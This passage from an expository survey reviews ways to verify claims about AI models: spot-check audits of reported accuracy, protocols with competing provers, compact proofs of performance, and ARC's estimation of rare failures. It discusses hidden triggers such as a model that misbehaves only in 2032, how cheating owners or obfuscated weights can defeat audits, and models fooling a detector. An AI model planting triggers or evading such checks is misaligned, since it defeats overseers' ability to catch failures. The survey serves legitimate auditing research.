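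Suppose the owner claims 80% accuracy and the auditor must reject a model with 76%. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent results is too high by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²), and the same bound applies to averages that are too low. For t = 0.01, the bound reaches 5% when m is 14,979. A model that really is 80% accurate will therefore get at least 79% of about 15,000 sampled inputs right with probability at least 95%, so the auditor can reject any report below 79%.

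If the model is only 76% accurate, it gets at most 77% of the sample right, again with 95% probability. To reach 79%, the owner has to misreport at least 2% of the inputs, or about 300. The auditor rechecks 149 inputs, and the probability that it finds none of the false reports is at most 0.98^149, or just under 5%.

A cheat can succeed through a lucky sample or lucky rechecks, so the total chance of success may be close to 10%. Reducing it to 5% takes about 18,400 evaluations by the owner and 183 by the auditor.

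An auditor working alone would set the threshold at 78% and could tolerate a sampling error of two points, which requires about 3,750 tests by the same inequality. If a doctor needs ten minutes to grade each answer, the lone auditor pays for about 624 hours of grading, while the auditor who rechecks the owner's reports pays for 25. But the owner pays for about 2,500 hours, so the owner and the rechecking auditor together need four times as many hours of grading as the lone auditor.

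Couteau and colleagues argue that it is reasonable for the owner to bear this cost. The owner benefits from a favourable audit, may need the certificate to sell the model, and usually has more resources than any auditor. But if scoring is automatic and anyone can query the model, 3,750 tests cost so little that the auditor might as well run them.

Using Hoeffding's inequality also overstates the saving, because it holds for any true rate and so gives more tests than these rates require. With the actual rates of 80% and 76%, the lone auditor needs about 1,200 tests and the owner about 5,000 evaluations. The number of rechecks stays at 149, so the auditor does about an eighth of the work of testing alone, instead of a twenty-fifth.

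If the weights are secret, the auditor can demand succinct proofs only for the outputs it rechecks. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token proof, 149 proofs cost less than $10, while proofs for the whole sample of 15,000 would cost nearly $1,000.

### How the work grows as the gap shrinks

The next table repeats the calculation for smaller gaps, using Hoeffding's inequality throughout.

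| Gap | Owner's evaluations | Auditor's rechecks | Lone auditor's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 15,000 | 149 | 3,750 |
| 2 points | 60,000 | 299 | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 240,000 | 598 | 60,000 |

Halving the gap, g, doubles the rechecks but quadruples everything else. Couteau and colleagues prove that, in general, the number of evaluations needed grows in proportion to 1/g for the auditor and 1/g² for the owner. In an earlier protocol, published in 2025 by Amir, Goldreich and Rothblum, the owner's work grew with 1/g³.

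They also prove that no protocol can improve on these orders when the rates are well away from 0% and 100%. If a model's accuracy is slightly too low, a cheating owner can behave exactly as if a few more of the model's answers were right. The auditor can detect this only by evaluating an input that the owner is lying about. Roughly a fraction g of the inputs are like this, so the auditor needs about 1/g evaluations to find one.

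The limit on the total work follows from a different argument. If the owner and auditor together needed far fewer than 1/g² evaluations, a lone tester could carry out both roles and reach a reliable verdict with fewer tests than the statistical minimum.

An honest owner will also sometimes fail because of an unlucky sample. Couteau and colleagues show that this is unavoidable, because a protocol that always accepted true claims of this kind would need a number of evaluations proportional to the number of possible inputs.

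Much of the paper is about reducing the data that the parties exchange. In the more elaborate protocol, the owner reports only the total number of correct answers. Suppose the model got 5 of 8 questions right and the owner claims 6. The auditor secretly picks one question. The owner then claims a number of correct answers for each half of the list. The auditor checks that the two numbers add up to 6 and says which half contains its question. They keep splitting the chosen half in the same way until one question is left, which the auditor evaluates. However the owner distributes the extra correct answer, the auditor catches the lie with probability at least 1/8. Repeating the procedure with new secret questions makes detection likely.

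This resembles the sumcheck method, in which a prover who claims a false total also has to defend it step by step. It is hardly worth using for the 15,000 inputs in the example, because their yes-or-no results fit into less than two kilobytes. It is more useful when both sides can reconstruct the sample from a short random string and the list of results would otherwise be the longest message.

Spot checks can also reduce the work of verifying other quantities that take many evaluations to estimate. Data attribution, for example, estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour. In *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025), the prover does most of the evaluations and the verifier repeats a few of them. This reduces the verifier's work from on the order of 1/ε³ to 1/ε², apart from a small factor, where ε is the permitted error.

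### Rare failures

Many safety claims are about rare failures, and the owner's help is much less useful for these. Suppose the auditor must accept a model that produces harmful outputs 1% of the time and reject one that does so 3% of the time. An exact binomial calculation shows that 521 tests are enough without the owner's help, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 15,000 for this two-point gap. The auditor rejects the model if ten or more of the 521 outputs are harmful, and is wrong at most 5% of the time for either model. It needs so few tests because random samples vary much less when nearly all the results are the same.

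To pass off a 3% rate as 1%, the owner has to misreport 2% of the inputs. Even if the owner's sample is large enough to eliminate sampling error, the auditor needs 149 rechecks to have a 95% chance of catching a misreported input. So the owner's help reduces the auditor's work by at most a factor of 3.5.

The factor doesn't improve as failures become rarer. To distinguish failure rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, the auditor needs about 5,200 tests without the owner's help and at least 1,497 rechecks with it. If the owner claims that the model never fails, the help doesn't reduce the auditor's work. By the 3/n rule, about 3/g tests without a failure rule out a failure rate above g, and the auditor needs just as many rechecks to find failures the owner has hidden. Couteau and colleagues acknowledge that their 1/g² lower bound on samples doesn't apply in such cases.

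A recheck is also no more likely than an ordinary test to include a trigger that occurs in one input in 100,000. An honest owner with a large sample might find and report it, but the auditor can't rely on that.

### Real and generated inputs

The spot-checking protocol assumes that the auditor can draw inputs from the distribution that the claim is about. If the claim concerns real customers' questions, the auditor has to collect the whole sample itself, because a dishonest owner would send the questions that its model answers well. In the example, the auditor would need to collect 15,000 real questions, four times as many as if it worked alone, to avoid scoring about 3,600 answers. This is worthwhile only if collecting a question takes much less work than scoring an answer.

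Couteau and colleagues prove that when the rates are well away from 0% and 100%, the auditor needs on the order of 1/g² real samples under any protocol, however long it talks to the owner. Suppose the claim is true for one population of customers and false for another. If the second population is the real one, a cheating owner can say exactly what an honest owner would say about the first. The owner's answers then don't help the auditor tell the two populations apart, so it has to rely on its own samples and needs about as many as if it worked alone.

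The auditor can avoid collecting samples if a public program generates the inputs. The program turns a string of random bits into an input, such as a simulated customer's question, and always produces the same input from the same string. The owner and auditor can then agree on a short string, and both can derive the whole sample from it. The auditor generates only the inputs it rechecks, so it needs on the order of 1/g calls to the program instead of 1/g² real samples.

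The random string can come from a random beacon, a public source of numbers that nobody can predict or control. Couteau and colleagues suggest a lottery draw or the League of Entropy, which publishes random values at regular intervals. The owner first fixes the model, the generator, the scoring rules and the method for turning the beacon's value into inputs. Once the value appears, everyone can reconstruct the same sample, and the owner evaluates it once. Any number of auditors can then do their own rechecks, but because the beacon's value is public, they have to choose what to recheck using fresh randomness that the owner can't foresee.

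With a shared sample, the protocol can reduce the total work. Under the Hoeffding figures for a four-point gap, the owner and five or more auditors together do fewer evaluations than the same number of auditors would do independently. The owner can also use the same outputs for several claims. For the same gap and a 5% chance that the sample is misleading, the paper's formula gives about 18,400 inputs for one scoring rule and about 33,400 for twenty. The owner needs to run the model only once on each input, but a rule that requires human judgement needs a new judgement for each output.

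With real data, the auditors could share a sample only if they all trusted whoever collected it.

A certificate based on generated data covers only the generator's inputs. Applying it to real customers requires knowing how far the distribution of their inputs differs from the generator's. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. If this distance is 1%, the failure rate on real inputs is within one percentage point of the rate on generated ones. But the protocol doesn't measure the distance, and establishing it may require a large sample of real inputs.

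Even a small total variation distance between the generated and real inputs can cause a large error in the failure rate an audit measures for a small group. Suppose a group makes up 5% of both sets, and the group's inputs on which the model fails make up 1% of all generated inputs but 2% of all real ones. The distance can be as little as 1%, but the group's failure rate is 20% in the audit and 40% in reality. Couteau and colleagues add that generators tend to represent minorities and unusual inputs poorly, so such errors are likely.

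A certificate based on generated data can still be useful if the claim is about the model's behaviour on data from that generator. For example, a regulator might publish a generator of simulated medical cases and require 95% accuracy on them. The regulator would still have to use real data to study whether accuracy on the simulated cases predicts performance with real patients.

### When the two sides score differently

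In the simple protocol, the auditor rejects if any score differs from the owner's report. This is reasonable if a program does the scoring and both sides can reproduce the model's outputs exactly. But if people judge whether answers are harmful, they may disagree, and the auditor would then reject many honest owners.

Couteau and colleagues therefore consider an owner and an auditor with different scorers, both fixed in advance. κ bounds the average difference between the two scores, which for yes-or-no scores is the share of outputs on which the scorers disagree. Their protocol certifies the average according to the owner's scorer and works if g is greater than 2κ.

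In the earlier example, the claim is 80% accuracy and the gap is four points. If the scorers disagree on 1% of outputs, models with 80% and 76% accuracy by the owner's scorer may have 79% and 77% by the auditor's, which leaves a gap of two points. If they disagree on 2% of outputs, both models may have 78% accuracy by the auditor's scorer, and no amount of evaluation can tell them apart. Couteau and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no scores no protocol can work when the gap g is smaller than twice the disagreement rate κ.

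Disagreement between the scorers also increases the number of rechecks the auditor needs. If they disagree on 1% of outputs, and the owner's sample is large enough for sampling error to be negligible, the auditor's scores will differ from an honest owner's reports on at most 1% of inputs and from a cheating owner's on at least 3%. These are the same rates as in the example of harmful outputs, so the auditor needs about 520 rechecks, compared with 74 if the scorers always agreed.

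The formula in the paper's theorem gives a much higher number of rechecks. For a 5% error, it gives about 13,000 in this example, more than the 3,750 tests a lone auditor needs. The theorem is meant to show how the work grows as the gap shrinks, and an auditor shouldn't use it to plan an audit.

For graded scores, such as ratings, Couteau and colleagues improve the protocol by counting only large differences between the scorers. In one of their examples, where the two scores never differ by more than a tenth of the scale, this cuts the number of rechecks to about a twentieth, ignoring constant factors.

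The condition is hard to meet for claims about harm. If two scorers agree on 95% of outputs, the gap has to be more than ten points. To distinguish harm rates of 1% and 3%, they have to agree on more than 99%. Couteau and colleagues point out that disagreement is particularly common in judgements of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness. The protocol also relies on an unverified value of κ. If the owner's scorer is more lenient than the auditor assumed, the guarantee no longer holds.

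A lone auditor doesn't face this problem, because it can measure and publish the harm rate according to its own scorer. Other people may dispute the scores, but the result doesn't depend on how closely they match the owner's.

### Comparing a model with the alternatives

An accuracy of 80% may be excellent or poor, depending on what other models can achieve. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2021) studied how a verifier can check that a model is nearly as good as the best one in some class. They called this PAC verification, after the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning.

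Suppose a company says that its rule for predicting loan defaults is within one point of the best rule that uses only three facts about the applicant. An auditor can easily measure the company's error on a random sample, but would more or less have to train the best three-fact rule to find out how well it does. In an interactive proof, the company acts as the prover and the auditor as the verifier. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) describes the aim as letting the verifier use fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn without the prover's help.

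How much the prover can help depends on the class. In *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024), the verifier checks rules that depend on only k out of n yes-or-no facts, assuming all combinations of facts are equally likely. The number of examples it needs is proportional to 2^k and doesn't depend on n. For rules that use three facts, the verifier needs the same number of examples whether the application form has 50 questions or 5,000. But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which verification takes nearly as many examples as learning.

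Caro, Eisert and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing*, prove a more general limit for problems where the verifier must distinguish one acceptable case from many unacceptable ones. If the verifier could imitate what an honest prover would say in the acceptable case, talking to a prover doesn't reduce the number of queries the verifier needs. As with real data, a cheating prover can answer as an honest prover would in a case other than the real one.

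### Two competing provers

With a single prover, the auditor has to find a lie by chance, but a second prover with the opposite interest can point it out. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) considers a buyer who has to choose the more accurate of two models and can question two competing provers, such as the models' vendors. One prover is honest, but the buyer doesn't know which.

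Their example is a pair of models that predict how proteins interact. To check a prediction, a laboratory may have to make the proteins and examine them with an electron microscope. In the simplest protocol, the buyer sends random proteins to both provers, who report each model's predictions and the true results. If the provers agree on everything, their reports are correct, because one of them is honest. If they disagree, the buyer checks one disputed value, which takes at most one experiment. This exposes the liar, and the buyer uses the other prover's reports for everything else.

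To estimate a model's error to within η with a single prover, the buyer needs on the order of 1/η experimental results that the prover hasn't seen. A precision of one percentage point requires about a hundred, ignoring constant factors. With two provers, the buyer needs only one result, though the provers must still run their own experiments.

The comparison is harder when both models are very accurate. If one fails on one protein in a million and the other on two in a million, a sample of ordinary size will probably show no difference between them. But the buyer can ignore every protein for which the two models make the same prediction, because then both are right or both are wrong. Canetti and colleagues give a protocol in which the provers help the buyer draw a random sample from the remaining proteins, and a dishonest prover can't distort the sample.

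When answers are scored as right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely, the buyer ends up with a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, except with a small probability that the buyer can set. The buyer can make ε as small as it likes. This requires more communication, but the buyer still checks only one true result. If the better model is wrong on 1% of inputs and ε is 0.1, the chosen model is wrong on at most 1.1%.

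For other input distributions, and for scores that measure how far a prediction is from the truth, the guarantee is much weaker, with a factor of 3 + ε. If ε = 0.1, the buyer could end up with a model whose average error is 3.1 times the better model's.

If the provers know nothing special about the models, the number of inputs they must examine to achieve this precision can grow exponentially with the length of an input. Canetti and colleagues show that, if certain standard problems are as hard as most computer scientists believe, no general protocol with a purely relative guarantee can avoid exponential work, even when everyone can inspect the models' code. If the buyer also accepts a small absolute error, the provers need far fewer evaluations.

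The theorems assume that one prover is honest, so they don't cover two vendors who collude or who make the same mistake about the true results. Canetti and colleagues suggest that such protocols often still work when both provers are selfish but have opposing interests, and point to similar systems in commercial use that pay participants for telling the truth. The guarantee is also only comparative, so the protocol picks one of the models even if both are too inaccurate to use.

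## Proofs and explanations that cover a whole model

A random sample provides little evidence about failures too rare to turn up in it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An auditor could draw a million inputs from this year's traffic and find nothing wrong. Changing the date in the prompt might expose the fault, but nobody can try every such condition.

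The weights already determine what the model will do in 2032, so a person who understood them could work out that behaviour now. Short proofs of good behaviour probably don't exist for every network, but a particular network may have one. Researchers have proved that some networks give the same answer to all inputs close to a given example. For very small networks, they have also proved lower bounds on the average score over all possible inputs. Some researchers now hope to use the weights to estimate how often a model fails when failures are too rare to find by sampling, though without a proof of how far off the estimate is for that particular network.

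### Inputs close to one example

A local robustness certificate proves that a network's answer stays the same for every input within a fixed distance of one example. For an image classifier, it might prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% never changes the label given to a particular photo of a stop sign.

One way to prove this is to feed ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ and replaces negative results with zero. If x₁ is between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6, the result is between 1.2 and 1.8. If the network's answer changes only when this result falls below 1, this one calculation proves that the answer stays the same for all of the infinitely many inputs in those ranges.

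The ranges can be wider than necessary. Suppose two units both output x₁ and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The difference is always zero, but a program that has only the two ranges must allow for anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Over many layers, this excess width can grow until the program fails to certify a network that is robust. Tracking how the units are related gives narrower ranges but takes more computation.

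*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that most earlier work on formally verifying neural networks proves local properties like this. Certificates for a thousand photographs don't cover another photograph unless it is nearly identical to one of them. Local certificates also work poorly for language, because two prompts can mean the same thing with no words in common, and adding "not" to a prompt can reverse its meaning. They can also miss a trigger that is far from every example the verifier starts with.

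### Compact proofs of average performance

Gross and colleagues set out to prove that a model's average score over a whole distribution of inputs is at least some number b. Their witness is a program that calculates b from the model's weights, together with a mathematical proof that, for any weights, the program never returns more than the true average. The verifier checks the proof once, then runs the program on the model's weights to get the bound.

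The people who write the program use their understanding of how the network works, but the verifier doesn't have to share it. Wherever the program can't show that the model is right, it counts the model as wrong. If their understanding is mistaken, the bound is therefore lower than it needs to be, but still true.

The test case was a set of 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so the researchers could also run every network on all of them. This was not feasible for inputs longer than four numbers. On average, the networks were right 99.92% of the time.

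Each network has one layer and one attention head, a component that sets how much weight each number in the input gets. By studying the networks' parameters, the researchers found that increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. With the input 40, 39, 38, 20, for example, 40 gets about 73% of the weight, 39 gets 21%, 38 gets 6% and 20 gets almost nothing, so the network outputs 40.

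The researchers turned this explanation into 102 proof strategies, which use it to different degrees. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the bound. The table shows six strategies, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic proof | 2^25 | 95.3% |
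| Shorter proof | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Shorter proof without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Shorter proof with one component simplified | 2^21 | 63.3% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on the error | 2^21 | 0.0003% |

The cubic proof checks only inputs that contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Take the input 12, 30, 7, 25. The mathematical argument shows that the network must answer correctly here if it does so on simpler inputs such as 12, 30, 12, 25 and 7, 30, 7, 25. The program therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it also saves work by assuming the least favourable order. It needs about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every possible input, or roughly two per input.

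The shorter proof needs only about one operation for every eight inputs, but it proves much less. The networks correctly answer most of the inputs that either proof fails to cover. The cubic proof leaves out about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, while the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

### How small errors add up

To make the proof shorter than the cubic one, the program has to stop going through combinations of three numbers. Instead, it finds the worst case for different parts of the network separately and adds the results. Suppose one part contributes 10 when a certain input number is small and 0 when it is large, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. But the worst case for each part is 0, and a program that treats them separately adds these two worst cases even though they can't happen together, so it can prove only that the total is at least 0.

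The averaging trick in the table recovers some of this loss. If the second part depends mainly on the number that both parts share, the program can move the second part's average contribution into the first calculation and treat only the small remainder separately. In the example, this recovers the full 10. For the 151 networks, the trick raised the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

Simplifying the network causes a similar problem. In the matrix that determines how strongly the head attends to each input, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so dropping everything else changes very little. But this matrix is the product of four others, and multiplying them out takes a lot of the work that a shorter proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound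 on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the proof useless. The last row of the table shows how bad a crude bound can be, since 0.0003% covers only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

In practice, unrelated errors tend to cancel. If 10,000 errors are each +1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically around 100 in size, but a proof that can't rule out their all having the same sign has to allow for 10,000. In a deep network, each layer can then magnify the error bound from the layer before. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up. If so, understanding the main mechanism very well won't be enough to prove a good bound.

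Black-box testing supports a much higher accuracy figure for these networks. A tester who tried 3,000 random inputs and saw three mistakes could say with 95% confidence that the accuracy was above 99.7%. The compact proofs give bounds that are certain, but the cubic proof's bound still allows failures on one input in 21. To exclude failures more common than one in a million, a proof would have to establish 99.9999% accuracy, and even a small amount of slack in the bound would prevent that.

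The proofs may be more useful as a test of explanations. For a given proof length, the bounds tended to be better for networks that the simplified explanation described more accurately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four approaches to explaining neural networks in *Evaluating Explanations* and called compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities philosophers look for in a good explanation. Their assessment is philosophical and doesn't extend the proofs to larger models. Jaburi also contributed part of one of the original proofs.

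Gross and colleagues suggested another method, which is to work out the typical effect of errors instead of assuming the worst. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has made this approach its main line of research.

### Estimating without a proof

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a program that reads a model's output and reports a catastrophe only if three conditions all hold. Suppose each condition holds for one input in a million. Someone who studied the model and the program and found the conditions to be independent could multiply the three probabilities to get 10^−18. Sampling would take around 10^18 runs to produce such an event, but only about three million to roughly estimate the three separate probabilities.

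The saving depends on the three conditions being independent. Without independence, we can only be certain that they hold together on at most one in a million inputs. The true probability could be that high, a trillion times the estimate, if one unusual kind of input satisfies all three. A proof that needed the smaller number would also have to prove independence, whereas an estimate can assume it until someone finds a reason to doubt it.

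The Alignment Research Center wants to find estimates of this kind automatically, from explanations that may be as long and incomprehensible as the network itself. A program called the estimator, rather than a person, reads the explanation. The center conjectures that this can always work at least as well as running the model on random inputs, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

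More exactly, the conjecture says that every network architecture has an estimator, and that every set of weights has an explanation not much longer than the weights. The estimator receives the weights, the explanation and a tolerance ε, and has to satisfy three conditions:

1. It takes no more time than about 1/ε² runs of the model.
2. Its squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the model's output, which is what the average of 1/ε² random runs would achieve.
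3. It works out the answer from the structure of the network, without assuming that inputs it hasn't tried behave like those it has.

If ε is 0.01, the estimator has as much time as 10,000 runs take. For a yes-or-no outcome that occurs half the time, its typical error can be at most half a percentage point.

The third condition has no formal definition yet. Suppose an explanation gives no reason to expect an average output other than 0, but the model outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A tester would conclude that the average is close to 1. The estimator has to count those 100 inputs as 1 and all the others as 0 on average, so its answer stays very close to 0. This avoids assuming that the model's behaviour in tests is typical, which is false for a model with a trigger, though the answer looks perverse. If the model does output 1 on every input, the Alignment Research Center expects there to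 be a short explanation of why, and an estimator that has this explanation should answer 1.

### Why the explanation can't just contain the answer

As stated, the conjecture is trivial, because the explanation could just be the correct average and the estimator could copy it. To prevent this, the Alignment Research Center splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator must estimate the average over x for a randomly drawn context.

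For example, c might be the instructions a company gives its chatbot and x a customer's message. The estimator would have to estimate how often the chatbot refuses to help under whatever instructions it receives. There are about 10^30 possible contexts even if each is only 100 bits long, so an explanation no longer than the weights can't list all the answers. It has to contain something that helps with contexts in general, as an understanding of the network would.

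The guarantee applies only to the average over random contexts, so an estimator could satisfy it and still be badly wrong about a few of them. The formal principle therefore gives no assurance about a question that someone chose because its answer is unusual, and a question about a hidden trigger could easily be one of these.

Even if an explanation exists, somebody still has to find it. A second version of the principle therefore requires a program that builds the explanation by following the model's training from start to finish, and that takes about as long as the training itself. Each time training adds structure to the weights, the program would add a description of it to the explanation. Even if this worked, it could double the cost of training a model, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

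The estimator doesn't check that the explanation is true. Suppose training consisted of trying many random sets of weights and keeping one whose average output was unusually high. The explaining program would have had access to this process and could report it, but it couldn't give a short proof, so the estimator would have to rely on the report. Making the explanations checkable would multiply the estimator's running time by roughly the size of the weights. For a model with a billion parameters, the equivalent of 10,000 runs would become at least 10 trillion, and the Alignment Research Center doesn't expect that much computation to be feasible.

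The explanation is therefore not a witness, because a dishonest owner could supply one that makes the estimator produce a falsely reassuring number. This may not matter to an owner who wants to reduce a risk in its own model, but an outside auditor would have to run the explaining program during training or trust whoever did. A succinct proof that the owner ran the program correctly would solve this problem in principle, but proofs of training are still very slow, even for networks with ten million parameters.

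### Wide networks with random weights

In May 2026, the organisation published a case in which an estimator outperforms sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which each unit adds up weighted outputs from the previous layer and applies a fixed function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The networks had random weights and were not trained. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over inputs that follow a bell curve.

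The average output of a single unit can be calculated in one line. Suppose a unit takes two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. It computes 3x₁ + 4x₂ and replaces negative results with zero. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 9 + 16 = 25, so its standard deviation is 5. The unit's average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. A tester who estimated this average from 100 random runs would typically be off by about 0.3.

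The next layer is harder because its inputs are no longer independent and no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues track summary numbers called cumulants. The first are the means, the next are the variances and covariances, and the rest describe departures from a bell curve. Their algorithm starts with the cumulants of the inputs and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without ever running the network on an input. The last layer's means are the estimate.

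The list of cumulants is infinite, so the algorithm keeps only those up to some order K. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many small contributions, so the distribution of its values is close to a bell curve, and cumulants matter less as their order increases. If the network has n units per layer, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs, and each run takes on the order of n² operations because every unit in a layer receives input from all n units in the one before, for a total of n²/ε². The best version of the algorithm needs only n/ε², a factor of n fewer, ignoring constants. Wu and colleagues prove this for a fixed number of layers, polynomial activation functions, and ε at most of order 1/n. They think the proof could be extended to other activation functions, including ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

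The proof doesn't establish how large the gain is at a particular width, so the researchers measured it on networks with up to 256 units per layer. To find the true averages, they ran the networks about 17 billion times. At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the algorithm needed about 1,000 times fewer operations than sampling for the same accuracy. With four hidden layers, the gain was usually between 10 and 100 times, and sometimes more than 100. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

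These gains are in arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for the hardware.

The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. The researchers replaced the last step of a four-layer network with a test of whether the result exceeds 3, and estimated how often it does. Using about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network, the algorithm had an error under 30% for events with a probability of around one in 570,000. A tester who saw no such event in 5,695 runs could conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability was below about one in 1,900.

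But these errors are averages over random weights, and a few networks could have much larger errors. Wu and colleagues don't prove an error bound for any particular network, so their method doesn't protect an auditor against an owner who picks the weights. Such an owner could plant a trigger, which random weights are very unlikely to contain.

### Rare outputs of trained language models

In an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often small trained transformers with one, two or four layers produce rare outputs. They chose tokens that the models output on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and allowed each method about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model. With that much computation, ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of a given token.

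The researchers compared two approaches. One, importance sampling, deliberately draws inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects for the oversampling. If it draws some inputs 1,000 times as often as they would normally occur, it counts each of them as one thousandth of an input. It is hard to find inputs that produce the output at all, so the researchers searched for them using the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output.

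The other approach, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary inputs and records the internal values just before the output, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the rare token. One version splits each record into two parts, assumes the parts are independent, and combines every first part with every second part. A thousand runs then give a million artificial records, and the method counts how many would produce the rare token.

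Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. This is a setback for estimating risks from a model's internals, at least with methods this simple. Importance sampling also has an advantage for verification, because a sceptic can run every failing input it finds. It is a form of red-teaming that also estimates how common the failures are.

Searching for inputs can't always work. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function with 256-bit outputs. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate as 2^−256 by treating the function as random. A well-hidden trigger might be just as hard to find. Importance sampling would then give a probability of zero, while an estimate based on the model's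 structure might be above zero.

The experiment was also much simpler than a real safety problem. The inputs were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the event was a single token, which a developer could block with a filter. A model that carries out a harmful plan does so over many tokens, often using outside tools.

### What stands between this and a large model

The algorithm for random networks starts from a bell curve and tracks the simplest departures from it. Training can make a few complicated departures important, and the algorithm would drop them. The Alignment Research Center hopes to identify which ones to keep by using an explanation that is updated after each training step. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. It concedes that the inductive step is missing and will probably be much harder. So far it has reported only partial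 progress on networks with two layers of weights in which training changes just the second layer.

The Alignment Research Center is trying to fully explain tiny networks. Its *AlgZoo* presents trained models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters as challenging test cases. FlashProve, by contrast, can produce a succinct proof of a calculation by a language model with 400 billion parameters. Proving that a model did a calculation only requires following its steps, while predicting its behaviour from the weights requires knowing what the steps achieve.

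*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, reports that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a model and turning it into a useful explanation. It adds that continued failure to find one would be a huge red flag.

The same essay discusses a cryptographic obstacle. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no feasible analysis of its code reveals anything except how it responds to inputs. If an adversary could scramble a model's weights this way, an auditor with full access to them would learn no more than a black-box tester. This is one reason the group wants to follow the training process. It also means the method may not work on a finished model whose training nobody recorded.

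Real data causes a different problem. A language model may have learned that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia, but no analysis of its weights will show why this is true, so the explanation has to take some such facts for granted. But it would be useless for safety if it also took for granted that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. The Alignment Research Center proposes to learn about the inputs from samples and derive the model's behaviour from its structure. It argues that training may have shaped the model to fool people, while nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. The center has spent very little time working out the details.

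*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by the organisation's returning executive director, describes two bets that ARC's plan depends on: that everything a computation does has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation isn't much harder than producing the behaviour. The director thinks the first is very likely to be true and puts the chance of the second at less than 50%. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete, and sees a significant chance of learning within 6 to 12 months if the approach is going to fail.

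Even a successful estimator would need someone to supply a program that recognises catastrophic outputs, because it can only estimate how often a model's outputs meet an exact condition. The Alignment Research Center suggests building this detector from a group of language models that carefully investigate each output. It acknowledges that a model cleverer than the detector could find ways to fool it. Even a perfect estimate would then give the rate at which the detector flags outputs, rather than the rate at which outputs are catastrophic.

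## When the checker is a person or another model

Some claims, such as "this summary is fair", can't be checked by a program. A person or a trained model has to judge them from an argument, a quotation or a worked solution, and may accept a false claim because the evidence offered for it is persuasive. Soundness depends on how often this happens. Amit and colleagues could prove soundness from the design of their divisor checker, but nobody can do this for a human judge or a trained model.

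Repetition also becomes less useful. Suppose a judge accepts 10% of false claims in each round, and a claim has to pass three rounds. If the errors are independent, a false claim passes all three with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. If the judge always errs on the same claims, 10% of false claims get through, however many rounds there are. If 5% of false claims fool the judge every time, and random errors on the others bring the per-round total to 10%, three rounds let through about 5%.

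These figures are averages over some mix of false claims. A prover that learns which claims always fool the judge can make only those, and all of them will pass.

Real judges make recurring errors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites research in which strong language models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, but favoured answers because of their position or length, or because the judge had written them. Asking the same model again doesn't remove such a bias. People have similar weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of fact-checking in which explanations from a language model made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

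### Quotations as witnesses

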